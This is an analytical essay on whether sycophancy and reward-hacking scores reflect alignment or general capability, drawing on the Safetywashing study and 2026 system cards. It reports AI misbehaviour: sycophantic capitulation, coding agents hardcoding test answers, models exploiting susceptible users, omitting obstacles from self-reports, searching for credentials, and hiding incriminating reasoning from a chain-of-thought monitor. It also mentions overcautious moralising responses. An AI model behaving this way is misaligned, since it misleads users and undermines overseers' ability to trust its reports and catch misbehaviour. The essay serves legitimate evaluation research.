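# Do sycophancy and reward-hacking scores measure alignment or general capability?

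## Sycophancy, reward hacking and general capability

AI developers test language models for sycophancy and reward hacking when they judge whether a model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers and users intend. Sycophancy is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Reward hacking is obtaining a high score or reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Developers publish rates for both when they release a model, and they tend to present a falling rate as progress in alignment. But the new model is usually also more capable than the old one, and greater capability might lower these rates for reasons that have little to do with alignment.

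Claude Sonnet 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is a typical case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, which reports its pre-release tests, lists clear gains over the previous Sonnet model, 4.6, in coding, search and professional tasks, as well as a marked improvement in sycophancy. The model's alignment may well have improved. But the same card puts Anthropic's Opus and Mythos models ahead of Sonnet 5 on almost every capability test, and on alignment too, so Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and the top models come out in roughly the same order on both. We would expect that order if a developer's alignment methods were getting better and it took most care over its best models, but also if its alignment tests were partly measuring capability.

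Capability and alignment do not always improve together, though companies like to advertise them together. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" (quoted in Transformer). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. The newer model did about as well on most alignment evaluations, and was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its own work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's admission and argues that unchanged scores amount to a decline, because such tests probably become more misleading as models improve. Anthropic likewise found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models, as it more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew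 to be false.

So capability does not drag every alignment score up with it. How far it does, and on which tests, is a matter for data.

### What the two terms cover

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia and it correctly answers Canberra. The user confidently objects that the capital is Sydney, but gives no evidence. The chatbot apologises and agrees.

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers, 44 of which deal with this sort of capitulation, more than deal with any other form. Other papers count praise for weak work, endorsement of a user's opinions, or silence about a false premise as sycophancy. The reviewers treat all of these as patterns in a model's outputs, regardless of motive, because most experiments can't observe intent directly. Of the 106 experts they surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem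 in current systems, but the experts agreed much less about which behaviours qualify.

Sycophancy tests also disagree about which models are most sycophantic. SycEval, which uses factual rebuttals, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic of the models it covers. ELEPHANT, which looks at validation and framing in personal advice, ranks Gemini as the least sycophantic of its own set. Whether sycophancy appears to rise or fall with capability may therefore depend on the test used.

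In the stock example of reward hacking, a coding agent (a model that writes and runs code over many steps with little supervision) has to write a function that converts dates from one calendar to another. It can see five tests that the function must pass. It writes a function that checks for the five dates in the tests and returns the expected answers. The function passes every test but can't convert any other date.

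Some evaluators set problems that have no legitimate solution, so any pass must be a hack. On coding problems of this kind, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of the time and its older Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0%, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's results.

Sycophancy and reward hacking are related failures. In both, the model satisfies an evaluator, such as a user or a set of tests, without serving the purpose of the evaluation. Ye and colleagues describe earlier work that classifies sycophancy as specification gaming, which means meeting the literal terms of a training objective while violating its intent. In that work, models that had learned to seek approval in simple conversations could go on to seek reward in more strategic ways.

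### One number for general capability

General capability is how well a model does across many kinds of task, and developers measure it with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, such as several hundred science questions scored by the percentage a model gets right. *AI Measurement Science*, a text from a Stanford laboratory, calls benchmarks the field's de facto measuring instruments and says that people often design them without any formal notion of validity or calibration. This criticism applies equally to safety and mathematics benchmarks.

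Models that do well on one ability benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the subjects have little in common. The research group Epoch AI compared benchmarks pair by pair and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order. The correlations were broadly similar whether or not the two benchmarks came from the same field. Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in human test scores in 1904.

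A second analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, identifies the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. This first component accounts for about half of all the variance and has positive weights on mathematics, coding and science tests. The next component is much smaller and only borderline significant. It separates Claude models, which are strong on agentic tasks and weak on vision and mathematics, from the rest.

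The essay offers two explanations for why the scores rise together. One deep ability may improve performance everywhere, or the abilities may be quite separate and developers pay to improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark results look much the same in both cases, though the essay takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the second.

The choice matters a good deal for alignment scores. If developers are improving everything at once, resistance to sycophancy could be one of the things they are working on. It would then rise alongside mathematical ability without either causing the other, and a correlation between capability and safety would partly reflect real safety work.

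Either way, a single number summarises the ability results fairly well, and the main current example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Individual benchmarks don't stay useful long enough to serve as that number. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, stopped separating strong models before a mock version of a selective American mathematics contest began to. In Epoch AI's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on the mock contest. By August 2025, GPT-5 scored 87% on the mock contest.

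The index gets round this by stitching benchmarks together, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Wherever the same models have taken two benchmarks, their results show which is harder, and a chain of such overlaps links old tests to new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the approach, which resembles item response theory, the statistics that lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula now in use:

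expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability nears the difficulty. The fitting procedure estimates all three from the benchmark results alone. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

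The index's units are arbitrary, so only comparisons between models are meaningful. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index came out, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon estimated by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes about half the time. Epoch AI has put Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 161, with an interval from 158 to 169. Anthropic computes an in-house version of the index, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* describes how the company uses it in its system card to judge whether progress has sped up.

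A single score such as the ECI inevitably loses information. A specialised model can score low and still excel in its own field, and a developer can inflate its models' scores by tuning them to popular benchmarks. Researchers also disagree about whether one factor is enough. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023, one that found a single general factor and another that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling).

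Correlations also depend on which models are included, as Epoch AI warns about its own. Models released years apart will rank in much the same order on almost any benchmark, which may not be true of models from a single year. A safety study that mixes models from 2023 and 2026 will likewise tend to find a strong correlation between capability and anything else that changed steadily over those years.

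### Ability and propensity

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition from philosophy: a system has the capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Propensity is what a model tends to do when it is able to do otherwise. The chatbot that gave up its correct answer, Canberra, could answer correctly, so its failure was one of propensity.

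Propensities affect results on ordinary tasks as well. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with strong communication skills but little propensity to manipulate, which will do worse at persuasion than its skills alone would suggest. The paper tests four propensities, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about). Among systems with similar abilities, differences in these propensities led to predictable differences in task performance.

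More ability is better, or at least no worse, but a tendency can also be too strong for the task. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) therefore gives each test item a lower and an upper bound, and estimates where on the scale a model sits. Deference to users is this kind of trait, since a model with none would ignore valid corrections. When sycophancy fell in Sonnet 5, for example, Anthropic also saw a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which discourage, dismiss or moralise too much. A test that counted only capitulations would have missed that increase.

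Behavioural tests cannot measure a model's propensity separately from its ability. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that practically every useful safety assessment today is behavioural, because researchers do not yet understand the internals of models well enough. Even ability tests depend partly on willingness, since a model that refuses the questions or holds back will score below what it can do.

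The results of a propensity test also depend on ability. A model can abandon the right answer about Australia only if it had that answer to begin with, and a model with weak knowledge of geography has better reason to change its answer. With the calendar function, a model that programs better has less need of a shortcut because it can write the real conversion, but it is also better at finding shortcuts.

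Changing the instructions while keeping the model fixed gives some indication of how much of the score reflects propensity. *Reward Hacking* reports that Mythos Preview's hacking rate on the impossible coding problems fell from 37.5% to 20.0% when Anthropic added a prompt against hacking. The model had the same programming skill in both runs, so that skill cannot explain the drop. But following an awkward instruction is itself partly a skill. The prompt lowered Opus 4.6's rate only from 45.0% to 37.5%, and on impossible tasks that involved operating a graphical interface, Opus 4.6 hacked more with the prompt (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

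General capability may contribute little to scores in some areas. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models will use simulated dangerous tools, concluded that general capability is "largely decoupled" from safety propensity. Circumstances mattered far more. OpenAI's o3 misused the tools at a rate of 2.2% in standard tests, but under pressure, rates among models with similarly low standard results rose as high as 59.3%. Misusing a dangerous tool differs from sycophancy and reward hacking, though, so the finding may well not apply to them.

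### Signs and ranks

From here on, a higher score on a safety benchmark means safer. The capability correlation is the rank correlation between capability scores and safety benchmark scores across a set of models. A positive value means that more capable models tend to score as safer. The measure comes from *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of how ordinary capability gains can be mistaken for safety gains.

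Many papers instead report failure rates, such as hacking rates or flip rates (the share of answers that a model changes after a user disputes them). These results need to be reversed before they are compared with scores where higher is better. This step is easy to forget, and skipping it leads to the opposite conclusion. Mythos Preview's hacking rate of 37.5% becomes a score of 62.5, and Opus 4.6's 45.0% becomes 55.0. Similarly, a correlation of −0.6 between capability and hacking rate becomes a capability correlation of +0.6.

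A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same models, here from least to most capable and from least to most safe. It is 1 if the orders match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if a model's place in one order doesn't help predict its place in the other.

A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, which suits a scale like the ECI. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the ECI's intervals, like those of IQ, depend on modelling assumptions, so ten points in one part of the scale need not equal ten points in another. But a rank correlation also ignores the size of any safety difference. A model that is barely safer than its predecessor rises by as many ranks as one that is much safer, provided no other model's safety score lies in between.

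## How capability correlation is calculated, and what the 2024 study found

In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues calculated the capability correlation for dozens of safety benchmarks. They used models from 2024 or earlier, which newer models have long since surpassed, so their results only show how safety scores moved with capability at that time. Other researchers still use the method.

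### Turning benchmark results into a capability score

The researchers started with a table with a row for each model and a column for each ability benchmark. Scores vary more widely on some benchmarks than on others, so the researchers rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An entry of 1 then means that the model scored one standard deviation above the average on that benchmark.

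Each model also needed a single score. Averaging its row would have counted every benchmark equally. The researchers used a weighted sum instead, with weights from the first principal component, PC₁, which captures the most variation between models. Multiplying a model's row by those weights gives its capability score:

capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ = w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂Bᵢ₁₂

Here B is the rescaled table, Bᵢ₁ is model i's entry in the first column, and w₁ is the weight on that column. Benchmarks whose results rise and fall with the others get larger weights than benchmarks that rank the models differently.

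The weighting may not matter much. adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) summarised the study in a forum post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. A reader asked why plain averages wouldn't be enough, and adamk replied that the weights were more principled but that averages would probably have led to very similar results.

The 12 ability benchmarks cover mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), knowledge (MMLU, MedQA and ARC Challenge), and common sense and reasoning (LogiQA, PIQA, HellaSwag, Winogrande, COPA, LAMBADA and BIG-Bench Hard). If they had nothing in common, the first component would capture about a twelfth of the variation between models, or 8%. If all 12 put the models in the same order, it would capture everything. It captured 70.8% for chat models and 78.3% for base models. (The share is λ/12, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations between the benchmarks. The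 researchers used rank correlations here too, so that a few extreme scores could not dominate.)

The study covers 27 base models, which have learned only to predict text, and 26 chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation. It scores the two groups separately. All the models have openly available weights, and they come from families such as Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Falcon and Gemma. Among the chat models, Mixtral 8x22B scored highest at 4.85 and the smallest Qwen1.5 model scored lowest at −7.56, where 0 is the group average. Size predicted scores only roughly. Llama-3 8B scored 1.10, almost the same as the much larger but older Llama-2 70B at 1.21.

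The main analysis leaves out closed models, partly because the researchers could not easily get the probabilities that some tests require. When they added GPT-4o in an appendix, it scored clearly above all the open models, so the main analysis did not cover the most capable models even in 2024.

### Correlating the score with a safety benchmark

The researchers then ran the same models on each safety benchmark and calculated the capability correlation with Spearman's formula. When no two models tie, it is

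ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Take five invented models, with rank 1 for the least capable or least safe and rank 5 for the most.

| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| E | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

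The squared differences add up to 36, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 36)/(5 × 24) = 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. In this group, the more capable models are mostly the less safe ones.

With so few models, changing one can greatly change the correlation. Suppose E's developer retrains it until it is the safest of the five. A, B and C each drop one place, and the correlation goes from −0.8 to +0.1. Real studies have the same problem. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' general knowledge with how reliably they recognised harmless agent behaviour as harmless. The correlation was 0.85 across the first nine models and 0.16 across 20.

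### What counts as a high correlation

*Safetywashing* gives correlations as percentages, so 67.5% means 0.675. This is the average correlation between pairs of its ability benchmarks for chat models, and the researchers use it as a reference point. A safety benchmark that correlates with capability about this strongly is hardly more distinct from capability than ability benchmarks are from one another. For comparison, the researchers cite a correlation of 81.5% between the math scores of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams designed to measure much the same thing. They count correlations below 40% as low.

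The main yardstick has held up fairly well with newer models. Epoch AI later found a median correlation of 0.73 between ability benchmarks, which is close to the 2024 average, though a median and a mean are not quite the same measure. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found even less separation. Tests of supposedly different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as tests of the same ability.

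The 67.5% standard is slightly lenient because it comes from comparing one benchmark with another. The capability correlation compares a benchmark with a combination of 12, which is less noisy and should correlate more strongly with almost anything related to ability. For chat models, the 12 ability benchmarks correlate with the capability score at 83% on average, from 61.5% for MATH to 89.7% for MedQA. That average is too strict a standard, since each of the 12 is part of the score, so a safety benchmark that reaches 83% is behaving very much like an ability test.

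### The results

Several well-known safety benchmarks did reach it or came close. The table gives their capability correlations, along with those for sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which an agent can seek power or cause harm. The last column shows correlations with training compute instead of the capability score, using the 21 of 26 chat models for which the researchers could estimate compute.

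| Benchmark | What it tests | Chat models | Base models | Training compute (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 70.3% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 69.7% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 64.2% | 79.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI (utility score) | Avoiding harm in text games | −49.9% | −48.3% | −31.6% |
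| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −65.6% | −66.8% |

MT-Bench correlated more strongly with the capability score than MATH did, even though MATH is one of the benchmarks used to calculate that score. A developer could therefore have raised any of the top three results by training a larger model on more data, without doing any safety work. The researchers concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were highly correlated with capability.

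A benchmark's name did not reliably indicate whether its scores correlated strongly with general capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, has two parts. In one, the question leaves out the information needed to answer it, so a model that picks a person is relying on a stereotype. This part had a capability correlation of −37.3%. The other part supplies the missing information, which makes it something like a reading test, and its correlation was 76.8%. Two ways of scoring calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had correlations that differed almost as much. Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models, where BBQ accuracy correlated more with reasoning scores than with other measures of bias. BBQ accuracy is also often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

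ETHICS tests whether a model knows what is right, while the sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI tests measure what it does. The researchers suggest that tests of moral knowledge are more likely to track capability than tests of propensity. They also warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation, which seems wise given the BBQ result. Consistent with this distinction, *PropensityBench* later reported a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety and their ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers.

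### Sycophancy got worse with capability

Half of the benchmarks tracked capability, but sycophancy scores tended to be worse for the more capable of these models, which more readily gave the answer that the user seemed to want.

*Safetywashing* lists this result among its "low" correlations because a developer could not use the benchmark to pass off extra capability as safety. But −66.8% is about as far from zero as the average correlation between two ability benchmarks. A model's capability therefore predicted its sycophancy rank about as well as its rank on one ability test predicted its rank on another, though more capable models tended to do worse on the sycophancy benchmark.

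A developer in 2024 who made a model larger and changed nothing else should therefore have expected it to do worse on this test. If a larger model did better, some other change was probably responsible, such as training aimed at sycophancy. This made progress on sycophancy harder to dismiss as a gain in general capability than progress on TruthfulQA. However, a weak model could score well on the test without any alignment work.

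The choice of ability tests made little difference. When the researchers recalculated the capability score from one type of benchmark at a time, sycophancy's correlation was −66.8% with mathematics, −68.6% with knowledge and −57.5% with common sense. The exact strength of the correlation is less certain. For 26 models, the 95% interval is roughly −85% to −36%, using a standard approximation that assumes the models are independent. Eight of the chat models belonged to a single family, Qwen1.5, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

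Chat training does not seem to have weakened the link between capability and sycophancy either, since the correlation is almost identical for base and chat models. On a test of resistance to human-written jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals), the correlation was −79.2% for base models but −31.4% for chat models. Developers had evidently reduced the tendency of more capable models to comply with such prompts.

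The researchers published a revised version of *Safetywashing* at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. It covers 22 chat models, 24 base models and 14 ability benchmarks, and its correlation for sycophancy is slightly stronger than the preprint's, at −0.73. The preprint classes sycophancy under machine ethics, while the conference version puts it under "rogue AI", with power-seeking and truthfulness. The conference version's opening figure also lists sycophancy among the problems "unsolved by scaling". The caption describes these problems as having no correlation with capability, which understates the result for sycophancy, because its correlation was strong and in the wrong direction.

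The two versions contradict each other on MACHIAVELLI. In the preprint, the correlations for chat models are −46.1% for power-seeking, −49.9% for utility and −52.9% for ethical violations. In the conference version they are +0.46, +0.48 and +0.55, and the text says that power-seeking declines as models become more capable. The sizes match so closely that one version probably has the signs wrong. MACHIAVELLI scores also varied little between models. The −49.9% in the table is therefore weak evidence, whereas the sycophancy correlation has the same sign in both versions.

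The researchers did not expect the sycophancy result to last. In a footnote to their forum post, adamk and colleagues observe that truthfulness had seemed less tied to scale among weaker models but had since become more closely tied to it, and they thought it reasonable to predict the same for sycophancy. Sycophancy's correlation with capability would have to change sign before one could say that capability helps. In the comments, adamk added that the team did not claim its correlations would hold for more capable models, or for models trained with new safety techniques.

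They would have welcomed such a change. The post says the ideal is to find training methods that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability.

### The study did not test reward hacking

The preprint's appendix lists every safety benchmark in the study, and none of them measures reward hacking. They cover human preferences, ethics, bias, truthfulness, calibration, resistance to attacks, dangerous knowledge and instruction following. MACHIAVELLI comes nearest, since its agents can do well in a game by behaving badly. But an agent that lies to finish the story is still playing the game as designed, whereas a coding agent that hardcodes test answers defeats the purpose of its task. The finding that half of safety benchmarks track capability therefore isn't direct evidence about reward hacking, and neither is the result for sycophancy.

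*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) fills part of this gap. The researchers took 11 of the smaller chat models from the 2024 study, reused their capability and sycophancy scores, and trained each model further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and learns from those that earn the most reward. The reward was a simulated user's satisfaction. Half of the users were susceptible, meaning that harmful encouragement or agreement with their politics could please them. The researchers then measured how much more each model exploited the susceptible users than the others.

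More capable models tended to be safer when acting as a therapist, but less safe when giving general advice or discussing politics. With scores signed so that higher means safer, the capability correlations were +0.63, −0.90 and −0.76, respectively.

To find out why, the researchers gradually made the advice setting more like the therapy one. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to stop exploitation from rising with model size. The results came close to those for therapy only after the researchers also stated the user's vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style between the two kinds of user. They infer that larger models are better both at heeding an explicit warning and at noticing from a user's tone that the user wants approval. Safety training, rather than size, seems to have protected users in the therapy setting, because two base models with about 7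 billion parameters exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did.

The old sycophancy scores predicted some of this behaviour. In the advice setting, models that had scored as less sycophantic exploited users less, with a correlation of −0.87. But capability predicted exploitation slightly better, with a correlation of 0.90, and the 2024 study had already found that sycophancy and capability were closely linked. With 11 models, it is hard to say whether the sycophancy test predicted anything that capability did not.

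These experiments used small, old models that learned to please a simulated user under a deliberately flawed reward. A finished coding agent cheating on its tests is a quite different case, and the correlation could differ there. Still, the same 11 models produced strong correlations, both positive and negative, which is a reason not to expect a single capability correlation for reward hacking.

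## The safetywashing argument and the objections to it

Critics of AI companies had a word, "safetywashing", for passing off capability gains as safety work before anyone had measured how much the two overlap. Adam Scholl proposed it in July 2022 in a post on the forum LessWrong titled *Safetywashing*, the same title as the 2024 study. Scholl was thinking of greenwashing, in which a company makes itself look kinder to the environment than it is. The post opens with the example of a two-acre butterfly preserve in California. The oil company Chevron reportedly spent little on the preserve and many millions on advertising it.

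Scholl's AI example was a new company that was training models to use every software interface in the world, which it called the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project would make AI less safe. The word "safetywashing" may be older, since one commenter remembered hearing it often while working on AI ethics in 2018.

In Scholl's account, greenwashing can be done in good faith. Hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels probably do a little good, and some of the people who put them up earnestly care. *Beware safety-washing*, a forum post from January 2023, defines safety-washing more strictly, as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that safety is a big priority for a company. One harm it lists is a weaker incentive to do real safety work, because a company has less reason to do that work if it can easily get the credit without it.

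Outsiders can rarely determine whether a company is misleading anyone. Dan Hendrycks, replying to Scholl, recommended a questionnaire in which researchers explain how their paper reduces the risk of existential catastrophe. Another commenter compared the questionnaire to the safety forms that psychology students fill in just before a deadline, and worried that it would produce more safetywashing.

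Hendrycks later contributed the idea for the 2024 study *Safetywashing*, which relies on measurement instead of explanations. *Safetywashing* applies its title term to any technique that people take for safety research even though it does not improve safety disproportionately to a system's other properties. The opposite is differential safety progress, which is improvement in a safety property beyond what general capability growth would have brought. The researchers compare AI with ordinary software, where engineers can usually tell a faster program from a more secure one. If speed and security were as hard to separate as capability and safety are in AI, someone could present a speed-up as security research.

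Under this definition, a researcher can safetywash without meaning to. The study names three sources of the practice but doesn't measure how common each is. Work from a safety team or a famous safety researcher tends to pass as safety work by association, even if the same paper would look like ordinary capabilities research under other names. Companies use safety metrics that track capability as public relations, especially when the public or regulators are watching. Researchers applying for grants have a reason to describe capability work in terms of safety.

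### The argument in steps

Applied to a published score, the argument goes like this:

1. The score rises with general capability.
2. Capability would have risen anyway.
3. The developer reports the higher score as progress in safety.
4. So the developer credits safety work with something that safety work did not cause.

Calibration makes a good example because the arithmetic is simple. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's confidence and what turns out to be true, where lower is better. For a model that has confidence c and is right with probability p, the score splits into two parts:

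Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first part of the Brier score is the calibration error, and the second depends only on accuracy. A hypothetical model that is always 70% confident and is right 70% of the time scores 0 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A larger successor that is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time scores 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but the successor's score is less than half as high because it is more accurate. A developer who announced the lower score as a safety gain would be safetywashing. In the study's chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for Brier scores and 20.1% for calibration error alone.

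### Does capability cause the rise?

A reader of the forum post by adamk and colleagues objected that a correlation across existing models mostly reflects how AI progress has gone so far. More capable models tend to come out later, and later models have usually had more safety training, which could produce the correlation by itself. The reader added that a researcher could shift the result by choosing the models strategically.

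adamk conceded that the correlations don't show a causal connection, and that they depend on the choice of both models and ability benchmarks. The team regards them as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models grow. The method makes most sense, adamk advised, within one class of models that developers made with the same mix of techniques, or even within one family. The researchers had compared base and chat models for this reason, and found a smaller and less consistent difference than they expected.

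The study's base-model results are a better answer. Stronger base models did better on ETHICS and TruthfulQA, where the correlations with capability were about 70%, and safety training can hardly explain that. Capability probably raised those two scores. For sycophancy the correlation was negative, so the argument's first premise, that scores rise with capability, did not hold in 2024. Outsiders can't repeat the base-model check on Claude or GPT-6, because the developers don't release the base versions.

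### Does it matter who gets the credit?

It is hard to dispute that capability would have risen anyway across the industry as a whole, but this is less clear for a particular training method. People who rate a model's answers prefer competent ones, so training on their ratings can improve capability and alignment scores together, and there may be no sensible way to separate the two effects.

Even if the whole argument is correct, it may not be a reason for concern. If a larger model repeats fewer medical myths, its users are safer, whether or not a safety team contributed. The study grants that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, but it recommends that safety researchers leave such problems to scaling and work on the ones that scaling won't fix. That is reasonable advice about research budgets, but a weaker criticism of a developer that tested its new model and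 truthfully reported safer answers.

*Safetywashing*'s second reply is that capability also makes some dangers worse. More capable models in the study knew more about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, so they scored as less safe on those topics, with capability correlations between −81% and −88%. A model can therefore improve on many safety tests while the overall risk goes up.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the model's system card. Anthropic considered the model its best-aligned release by a significant margin, but also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Misaligned actions had become less common, but a more capable model can do more harm when it takes them. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that this is the general trend, with alignment techniques improving more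 slowly than capabilities.

### Is the score a claim of progress?

Some benchmarks test whether a model has crossed a threshold. adamk and colleagues call these diagnostic and exempt them from their criticism, which they aim at "hill-climbing" benchmarks that researchers try to optimise. A sycophancy test can be either. If a developer uses it to decide whether a model is fit for release, only the score matters. But publishing the score next to the previous model's in a launch post is a claim of progress, so it also matters what caused the improvement.

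A benchmark's designers have little say in how developers report its scores. *Safetywashing* criticizes developers such as Google DeepMind for reporting the reading-test half of BBQ as a safety metric, even though BBQ's designers clearly presented it as a comparison for the half that measures bias.

One safeguard is to compare safety methods on the same underlying model, so that capability can't explain the difference. The researchers would rather build the control into the benchmark, because they doubt that people will keep following this kind of norm once a benchmark becomes popular. Early work on robustness to corrupted inputs, for instance, used metrics that controlled for capability, but later work moved away from them.

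### When scores barely vary

Another commenter thought that the study had picked the wrong statistic. A developer can exploit a score only if it goes up a lot with capability, and the slope of a fitted line measures that directly:

slope = correlation × (standard deviation of safety scores / standard deviation of capability scores)

This holds for the ordinary correlation, not for the study's rank correlation. If ten models score from 90.0% to 90.9% on a safety test, in exact order of capability, the correlation is 1, but nobody would launch a model because of a 0.9-point difference.

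One of the researchers largely agreed, and said they had used correlations as a standard metric across benchmarks. When capability has little effect on a score, a method aimed at the safety problem should stand out, so there is less room for safetywashing. The researcher thought this was usually true in practice, though "definitely not always".

Rare failures are one exception. A developer that cuts a failure rate from 0.2% to 0.1% has improved its score by only a tenth of a percentage point, but it can truthfully say that it halved the failure rate.

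### What the sign of the correlation implies

A strongly positive correlation with capability makes safetywashing easier, because a developer can raise the score by ordinary scaling. It may also be good news, since the problem should shrink as models improve, if the test captures the property that people care about. adamk and colleagues warn that a highly correlated benchmark may miss the ways that property could diverge from capability.

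A strongly negative correlation means the problem grows with scale, as sycophancy did in the 2024 study. But some negative correlations are by design. The weapons-knowledge tests count every correct answer against the model, so a well-informed model scores badly unless its developer has suppressed that knowledge.

A correlation near zero is harder to interpret. The property may be independent of capability, as calibration error seems to be. But random scores would also have a correlation near zero, so the study cautions that a low correlation is weak evidence of a benchmark's quality. Capability could also have two opposing effects that cancel out, as it might in reward hacking.

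### Claude Sonnet 5 and sycophancy

The study asks developers not to claim improved safety unless they have made differential progress. Few published claims come with enough information to tell.

Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, its less capable predecessor. The comparison therefore doesn't hold capability fixed.

How much this matters depends on how capability affects sycophancy now. If more capable models still tend to be more sycophantic, as they did in 2024, Sonnet 5 improved despite its extra capability, and Anthropic has if anything understated what its work achieved. If more capable models now tend to be less sycophantic, as the 2024 researchers thought might happen, some of the improvement came from the extra capability alone. The finding that Anthropic's top models are better aligned doesn't show which is true, because it concerns alignment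 in general.

Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible than Sonnet 4.6 to harmful system prompts and to prefilling, in which someone else writes the start of the model's reply. These results don't show how sycophancy changed, and a comparison between Sonnet 5 and an older model of about the same capability would be more informative.

### GPT-6 Astra and reward hacking

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model has the world's best alignment, then gives capability results such as 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The alignment results are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which mainly compares Astra with the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison can't show that Astra is better aligned than every other company's models.

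OpenAI's largest comparison of Astra and Sol used 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work with agents. For each task, OpenAI kept the conversation up to a certain point and had both models continue from there, with another model simulating the tools. An automated monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times (0.063% of tasks) and Sol 73 times (0.135%). It flagged milder misbehaviour in 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. It flagged reward hacking less often in Astra, but searching for credentials more often.

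The rate of serious flags fell by only 0.07 percentage points. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter statement for the launch, describes this as "roughly half as many flags" and doesn't mention the rise in credential searching.

OpenAI used the same tasks in this comparison but did not control for capability. Astra could probably complete more of them without cheating, which would lower its number of flags. The monitor also relied on each model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In other tests, OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there, so some of the drop in flags could reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

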